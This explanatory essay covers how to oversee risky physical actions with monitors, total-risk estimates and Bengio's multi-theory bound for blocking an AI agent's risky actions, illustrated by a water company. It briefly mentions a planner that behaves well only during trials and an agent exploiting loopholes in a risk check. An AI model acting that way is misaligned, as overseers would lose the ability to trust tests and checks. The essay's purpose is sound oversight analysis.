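In *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, Hong (2026) tested gradual drift by adding a slowly growing error to the velocity readings of four simulated robots. Below a certain rate of drift, detectors based on the world model's errors almost never raised an alarm, and above it they almost always did. More accurate world models didn't help the detectors catch slower drift, because the detectors judged each error relative to the model's usual errors.

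Some of Hong's other results are more worrying:

- No detector ever caught an error that rose and fell regularly. This is partly because a steady drift keeps growing while a periodic one doesn't, but the largest periodic errors were far above the model's normal ones. A pressure sensor that reads high on warm afternoons and low at night might escape notice in the same way.
- At one rate of drift, a one-legged robot fell over after 25 steps on average, before any detector raised an alarm. The detectors needed about 50 steps of data. (This robot was unstable anyway, and fell in about half the runs with almost no drift.)
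- On one two-legged robot, the false-alarm rate was between 12% and 44%, depending on the detector's settings.

If a monitor raises a false alarm on 10% of valve movements, a plan with 400 movements would produce about 40 false alarms. If one movement really goes wrong and the monitor catches it, only about 1 alarm in 41 is real, and the crew may have stopped paying attention by the time it sounds.

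A monitor can also keep learning after conditions change. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) compared such a monitor with a fixed one after unannounced changes to a robot's situation. In pairs of one failed and one successful run, the learning monitor gave the failed run the higher risk score 85.0% of the time, compared with 75.5% for the fixed monitor and 50% for guessing. Its false alarm rate stayed near the 10% target. However, it did only as well as the fixed monitor at first, and improved on it only as it learned which runs had failed. That is acceptable when a failure means a robot dropping an object, but a water company can't let mains burst so that its monitor can learn.

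### Where trials and monitors fail

**Irreversible actions.** When ordinary software breaks a rule, a monitor can often suspend it and let other code deal with the problem. Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, point out that this doesn't work for physical systems, because nobody can turn back time. They prove that a backup preserves safety if it replaces a bad command before the command takes effect. When the physical system stops matching its model, their proof requires the backup to step in where the mismatch begins, but a monitor can detect the mismatch only from its effects. Sentinel, the robot monitor in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), likewise detects failures as they occur and doesn't aim to predict them.

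Suppose the company's new chemical dissolves the mineral layer that lines old lead pipes. Tests at the taps might reveal lead within days, and the company could then stop dosing within the hour. But lead would keep entering the water because the layer wouldn't come back at once. A trial on one street would have confined the damage to that street.

**Delayed harm.** Suppose the chemical stops trout from breeding, and this takes six months to show. The company starts at about 0.03 milligrams per litre and doubles the dose every month as long as its comparisons show no harm. After six doublings it reaches the full dose of 2 milligrams, just as the first effects of the smallest dose could become visible. To learn from each step, the company has to wait longer than the delay, so someone must estimate how long harm might take to appear. With a six-month wait at each dose, the same series would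 take three years.

**Effects that appear only at full scale.** A trial notice to 200 households might work well because people who dislike boiling water can buy bottles. If 10,000 households receive the notice on the same evening, the shops run out. The vapour pocket is a similar problem, but the company could find it by raising the flow in small steps. Increasing the number of households in small steps is harder, because each trial notice can change how people respond to the next. A planner that can tell a trial from the real thing could also behave well only during the trials, and no number of successful trials would reveal this.

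**Quantities nobody measures.** The river model without insects would pass every check on water chemistry while the fish lost their food. Mitsch and Platzer study cases where the quantities that determine a model's accuracy can't be measured, so the monitor has to infer them from other readings. This can partly work for the main, because pressure waves travel more slowly in a pipe with thinner walls, and their speed gives some information about the average thickness. But one badly rusted patch, where the pipe will burst, hardly changes that average.

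**No safe state to return to.** Halfway through the work, the crew has cut the old main but not yet connected the new one. If an alarm goes off then, stopping leaves a hospital without water, going back means rejoining a worn pipe, and going on means relying on a model that has just failed. The company can reduce this danger by laying a temporary pipe first and delaying the cut until the reversible steps have gone as predicted. To do this, the engineers have to judge in advance which steps they can undo and how long undoing them would take.

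## Estimating total risk, including the chance that the model is wrong

For a step that the crew can't undo, the overseer has to settle on a risk figure before anyone acts. A verdict such as "at most 1 in a million" gives only the risk inside the model and leaves out the chance that the model is wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to include it. If X is the harm and A is the claim that the argument behind the figure is sound, then

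P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

The total risk is the chance that the model is right times the risk if it is right, plus the chance that it is wrong times the risk if it is wrong.

Suppose a proof limits the risk of a burst to 1 in a million. There is a 1% chance that the model behind the proof is inadequate, and if it is, a 10% chance that the pipe bursts. The total is

0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.001,

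or about 1 in 1,000. Nearly all of it comes from the second term. A better proof, with a limit of 1 in a billion, would lower the total by only about a tenth of one percent. Halving the chance that the model is inadequate would halve the total. Small trials can do that, and a wider safety margin can reduce the 10%.

The 10% is usually the harder number to estimate. When a model fails, the company is in roughly the same position as if it had no model, so a reasonable starting point is how often similar closures burst a pipe when nobody modelled them. If 1 in 500 did, the total risk is only about 1 in 50,000. But no such record exists for a novel action, and the record is a poor guide if a planner chose the plan for its score in the model, because the search favours plans whose danger the model misses.

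### How often arguments fail

Ord and colleagues use retractions to estimate how often scientific papers are seriously flawed. Journals in a large biomedical database had retracted about 6 papers in every 100,000. A statistical analysis of the same data estimated that they would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal faced as much scrutiny as the top ones. Ord and colleagues treat this as a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws, since many flawed papers may never be retracted. The estimate is only a rough guide for a water company, because some retractions are for misconduct and error rates probably differ between fields.

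They also divide an argument into three parts, each of which can fail. T means that the underlying theory is adequate, M that the model built from it is adequate, and C that the calculations are correct. Then

P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C).

In the valve proof, the theory is the conservation of mass and momentum, the model is one uniform pipe full of water, and the calculation is a multiplication. Even simple calculations go wrong surprisingly often. Studies suggest that hospital staff get the dose wrong in 1% to 2% of cases, and Ord and colleagues think it is not unreasonable to assume that risk analysts make a mistake in 1 in 1,000 simple calculations.

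Machine-checked proofs have made calculation errors much less of a worry, but the theory and the model can still be wrong. Suppose the chance of failure is 0.1% for the theory, 0.8% for the model and 0.1% for the calculation. A perfect proof checker would reduce the overall chance of failure only from 1.0% to 0.9%.

One of their historical examples is Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. Kelvin based it on how fast the planet was losing heat, before anyone knew that radioactive decay was producing more. Their example of a failed model is the Castle Bravo test, where they blame the failure on the neglect of lithium-7. Bates and Chadwick reject that explanation, so the example may rest on a flawed argument.

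### The collider that might have destroyed the Earth

Ord and colleagues applied the method to particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider started, some people feared it might create "strangelets", clumps of hypothetical matter that would convert the whole planet into the same matter. Physicists replied that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years. They calculated from the survival of the stars that the risk was below 2 in a billion per year of operation.

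Their argument had about 30 steps. If each had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the risk they reported. (That is the chance of a flaw in the argument, and the chance of disaster is much lower.)

The safety case contained a flaw. In 2005, after the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival so far was weaker evidence than it seemed. Their corrected estimate of the risk was below 1 in a trillion per year. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, but nobody could have known in advance that this one did.

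Some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva could create black holes. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10^−40. A figure that small is almost useless for estimating the total risk, because the chance of a mistake somewhere in the reasoning is so much larger.

Ord and colleagues show how low the total risk may need to be. Destroying the Earth would have killed 6.5 billion people at the time, so if society accepts at most 1,000 expected deaths, the total risk has to stay below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it overly bold to assume that without further argument. This may be too cautious, since a disaster would still need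 black holes to form, last and grow quickly, and a flaw in the safety argument makes none of these likely. But they are right that somebody should have estimated the chance of disaster given a flaw.

The most useful feature of the collider's safety case was that each argument covered some of the cases in which the others failed. Mangano and a colleague argued that any black holes would evaporate, that any that didn't would keep an electric charge that made them easy to stop, and that even if both claims were wrong, the survival of dense stars ruled out rapid growth.

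The water company can do the same. Suppose the hydraulic proof and a separate argument from tests on the iron each have a 1% chance of being flawed, and either is enough to show that the pipe will hold. If the flaws are independent, both arguments are flawed 1 time in 10,000, and the total risk falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 100,000. If both rely on the same 1962 drawing, the second might be flawed in 20% of the cases where the first is, and the total risk is about 1 in 5,000.

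Ord and colleagues also recommend checking a model's predictions of smaller, more common accidents. If the pressure model predicts one burst per million closures and one dripping joint per hundred, the company can at least test the second prediction by counting dripping joints. They also suggest having one team assess the risk while a second team tries to show that the danger is real.

Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning doesn't forbid everything, even though nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They say no plausible mechanism connects the two, so refusing to drop the pencil seems just as likely to cause the disaster. A company that wants to put a new chemical into a river can't use this argument, because there are plenty of plausible ways the chemical could cause a disaster.

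### Model error over a long plan

The chance of model error grows with the length of a plan. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple bound. If a plan has n steps, the model is wrong at each step with probability at most ε, and a proof shows that the plan is safe in the model, then the plan is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n.

With a 0.1% chance of model error per step, this is 90% after 100 steps, 67% after 400 and only 37% after 1,000.

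The other 63% is the chance that the model is wrong at least once, but most errors may be harmless. If one error in ten causes harm, the risk of harm is 1 in 10,000 per step and about 9.5% over 1,000 steps, which is still far too high for most plans.

The formula assumes that ε limits the chance of an error at each step, given that the model has been right so far. If the company knows only that each step on its own has at most a 0.1% chance of error, the guaranteed chance that the model holds throughout is 1 − nε, which falls to zero at 1,000 steps. In practice, errors often occur together. A wrong wave speed might affect all 400 valve movements or none, in which case the chance that the model holds throughout could stay close to 99.9%. Fewer plans would then fail, but each failure would affect many steps at once.

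It is also hard to show that ε is small. By the 3/n rule used for simulated runs, the company would need about 1.2 million comparisons between the model and real closures, with no errors, to limit the chance of any model error over 400 movements to 1 in 1,000. Even then, the result would apply only to steps that resemble the closures compared.

### A bound across many theories

The company could try to compute part of this uncertainty instead of guessing it. In their 2024 paper on blocking an AI agent's risky actions, Bengio and colleagues use the analogy of a committee whose members hold different theories of the world. One member has the true theory, but nobody knows which. A majority vote could be dangerous, because the member who is right may be in the minority. The committee would be safe if it always used the highest risk that any member predicts, but a single far-fetched theory could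 then block every action. Bengio and colleagues therefore ignore theories that have become too implausible.

The method works like this:

1. Give each theory a prior, which is its probability before anyone looks at the data.
2. After each observation, multiply each theory's probability by how likely the theory made that observation, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1.
3. Rank the theories from most to least probable. Keep each theory whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all those ranked above it.
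4. Use the highest risk that any of the remaining theories gives for the action.

Let δ be the chance of failure that the overseer will accept for the bound. Bengio and colleagues prove that if

α < δ × (prior of the true theory),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk is never higher than the number from step 4. This holds for every action at every point in time, so the chance that the bound fails doesn't grow with the length of the plan, although the risks of the separate actions still add up. It also holds when conditions change, as long as the true theory describes the changes.

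Suppose the company has three theories about its chemical:

| Theory | Probability, given the data | Risk of killing more than 1% of the trout |
|---|---|---|
| It breaks down within hours | 80% | 0.01% |
| It collects in the riverbed | 19% | 1% |
| It kills the insects that trout eat | 1% | 50% |

Averaging over the theories gives a risk of about 0.7%. If every theory had a prior of at least 10% and the company wants the bound to hold with 95% probability, α must be below 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. The insect theory then stays on the list, and the bound is 50%. Raising α to 0.1 would remove that theory and lower the bound to 1%, but the theorem would no longer guarantee anything.

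In this example the bound is more than 70 times the average, and excessive caution was also a problem in the paper's experiment. Bengio and colleagues simulated an agent that repeatedly chose among ten actions and learned from the rewards. A reward that was too high caused an explosion, which ended the run. With α near zero, the check rejected almost every action, so explosions were rare but the agent earned little. With α near 1, the check rejected few actions and explosions were common. At values in between, the check did about as well as averaging over the theories.

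Even a check that used the true theory often failed to prevent an explosion when it allowed actions with up to a 10% risk. If every action had a 10% risk, the agent would have about a 93% chance of dying during a 25-step run.

### When the true theory is not on the list

The theorem assumes that the true theory is one of the candidates and has a prior above zero. If nobody at the company had thought of the insects, the other two theories would share all the probability, and the bound would be 1%. Nothing in the calculation would show that a theory was missing.

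More data may not help. Bengio and colleagues explain that if the true theory is absent and the data come from an unchanging source, the probability gathers on the candidates closest to it in relative entropy. For a candidate τ, this is

Σ P\*(z) × ln( P\*(z) / P_τ(z) ),

where P\* gives the true probabilities, P_τ gives the candidate's, and the sum covers every possible observation z. It measures how well a theory predicts the kind of data people have already collected. A model without insects could predict years of ordinary river samples very well, and each new sample would make the company more confident in it, although it is wrong about a chemical that kills insects.

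The company could add a fourth theory called "something else", but that theory makes no predictions, so people would have to decide how probable it is and how much harm it implies, which are the two numbers in the second term of Ord and colleagues' formula. The Bayesian calculation can therefore weigh the models that somebody has written down, but people still have to estimate the risk from any others.

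Another difficulty is that no data can distinguish a theory that predicts when fish die from one that predicts when the survey team reports dead fish, as long as the reports are accurate. If α is small enough, both theories probably stay on the list, so the check can still block an action that would kill fish without anyone reporting it. Bengio and colleagues leave other problems open, including how to do the calculation for realistic numbers of theories and how to stop an agent from finding loopholes in the risk estimate. They hope that partial theories, like the cautionary stories people tell about what could go wrong, might avoid the need for one theory that is right about everything.

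Bengio now co-leads LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal that is developing a predictor called Scientist AI. LawZero describes it as a generator of ideas and a neutral estimator that checks them. In their 2026 paper on the predictor, Bengio and colleagues argue separately for its accuracy and its safety. Training rewards the predictor for explaining data, never for the consequences of its answers, and teaches it to distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true". They argue that under stated conditions, training is extremely unlikely to produce a predictor that deceives people in pursuit of hidden goals.

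This would be valuable, because an overseer can't use a predictor that knows about the insects and conceals them. However, LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) acknowledges that the argument doesn't cover one-off honest mistakes, and a predictor that had never considered the insects would be making one. LawZero has proposed experiments to test the paper's assumptions. In September 2026, Canada and Germany announced up to 300 million Canadian dollars for its work, and LawZero (2026) said Scientist AI was still in development.

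### The judge being replaced

A total risk of 1 in 1,000 is much higher than the 1 in a million given by the proof, but the person the model would replace also makes mistakes. Suppose an engineer has approved 1,500 closures without a simulator and 3 of them burst a pipe, a rate of 1 in 500. The model appears to be half as risky. But with only three bursts, the engineer's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 in 170 to 1 in 2,400, so we can't tell from this record which is safer.

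People's forecasting ability is easier to measure on public questions, where AI systems have almost caught up. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI forecasters on the forecasting platform Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 93.5% of the time. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026.

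When Wilson ranked people and bots individually, human professionals still took the top four places and six of the top ten. The choice of bots for the team also mattered, since a team of all 274 trailed the professionals by about 12 points. An overseer who averages every available model may do worse than one who selects those with good records.

Other comparisons are at least as favourable to AI. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AI systems came first, second and fifth in the Metaculus Cup that ended in September 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI models with people who have exceptional forecasting records. *Not So Fast*, from Good Judgment, a company that employs such people, objects that AI forecasts tied to market prices will move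 whenever the market does, even if the market is overreacting. It also says that AI hasn't matched the company's forecasters in work for clients, though it admits the sample is small.

None of these contests shows who is better at judging an untried action. A contest can only score questions whose outcomes become known, usually within months. If the overseer rejects a plan, nobody learns whether it would have caused harm.

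A leaf is also a question about what would happen if the company acted, whereas most contest questions are about what will happen. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute expect gradual improvement. They are testing causal forecasts in Freeciv, a strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes, which they can't do with a real river.

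Contest scores also barely reflect errors about rare harms. The Brier score, for example, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't. A forecaster who gives 60% to events that happen half the time does worse by an average of 0.01 points per question than one who gives the true probability. For a forecaster who gives 1 in 100,000 to events with a true probability of 1 in 1,000, the difference is about 0.000001 points. The second mistake affects the score about a ten-thousandth as much as the first, even though it matters far more to a water company.

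Forecasters may also do badly when the past is a poor guide. According to Astral Codex Ten, leading human and AI forecasters in summer 2026 gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, that year. In November, Alpöge proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, with Claude. A single miss at 5% is weak evidence, but forecasters have underestimated AI progress year after year. They usually start from how often similar things have happened, which they can't do for an action nobody has tried.

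### Choosing the model, a person, both or neither

The overseer still has to decide, and rejecting a plan is also risky, because the worn main might burst if nobody replaces it. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that when doing nothing is simply another option, people have to work with rough and disputed probabilities from experts.

A judge can approve a harmful action or reject a safe one. Let q be the share of proposed actions that are harmful, m the share of harmful actions that the judge misses, and f the share of safe actions that the judge rejects. If a harmful action costs H and rejecting a safe one costs D, the average cost per proposed action is

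q × m × H + (1 − q) × f × D.

The overseer should estimate the expected loss from relying on the model alone, relying on a person alone, requiring both to approve, and using neither, which means rejecting or redesigning the action. The overseer then chooses the option with the lowest expected loss. If there is also a fixed limit on risk, the chosen option must meet it after including the chance of model error.

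In the table below, 1% of proposed actions are harmful and rejecting a safe one costs £10,000. The model rejects 10% of safe actions and the person rejects 5%. Their errors are independent.

| Harm, and share of harmful actions missed | Model | Person | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £1 million; model misses 2%, person 10% | **£1,190** | £1,495 | £1,456 | £9,900 |
| £10 million; model misses 2%, person 10% | £2,990 | £10,495 | **£1,636** | £9,900 |
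| £1 million; model misses 50%, person 10% | £5,990 | **£1,495** | £1,936 | £9,900 |
| £10 million; each misses 50% | £50,990 | £50,495 | £26,436 | **£9,900** |

The top row might describe a routine closure that the company has often modelled. The second row has the same judges but a much greater harm, so a second opinion is worth the extra rejections. In the third row, the model lacks a mechanism that a local biologist knows about. The bottom row is a novel action that neither judge can assess well, so the company should look for a different action, such as a smaller dose or a reversible step.

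Using both the person and the model helps less if the person sees the model's verdict first or tends to miss the same harmful actions. If they always missed the same ones, the bottom-row figure for "Both" would rise from £26,436 to more than £51,000.

The company can choose without knowing the exact error rates. With the costs in the top row, the model alone is cheapest if it misses less than about 5% of harmful actions, and the person alone is cheapest if the model misses more than about 6%. To show with 95% confidence that the model misses less than 5%, the company would have to test it on about 60 actions known to be harmful, and the model would have to reject them all. For ordinary valve closures, the company can collect these actions from past accidents. A novel action has no such record, so the engineers have to choose a plausible range for m and check whether the same option is cheapest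 throughout. If it isn't, and nobody can narrow the range with a safe trial, they should use the highest plausible value for each judge.
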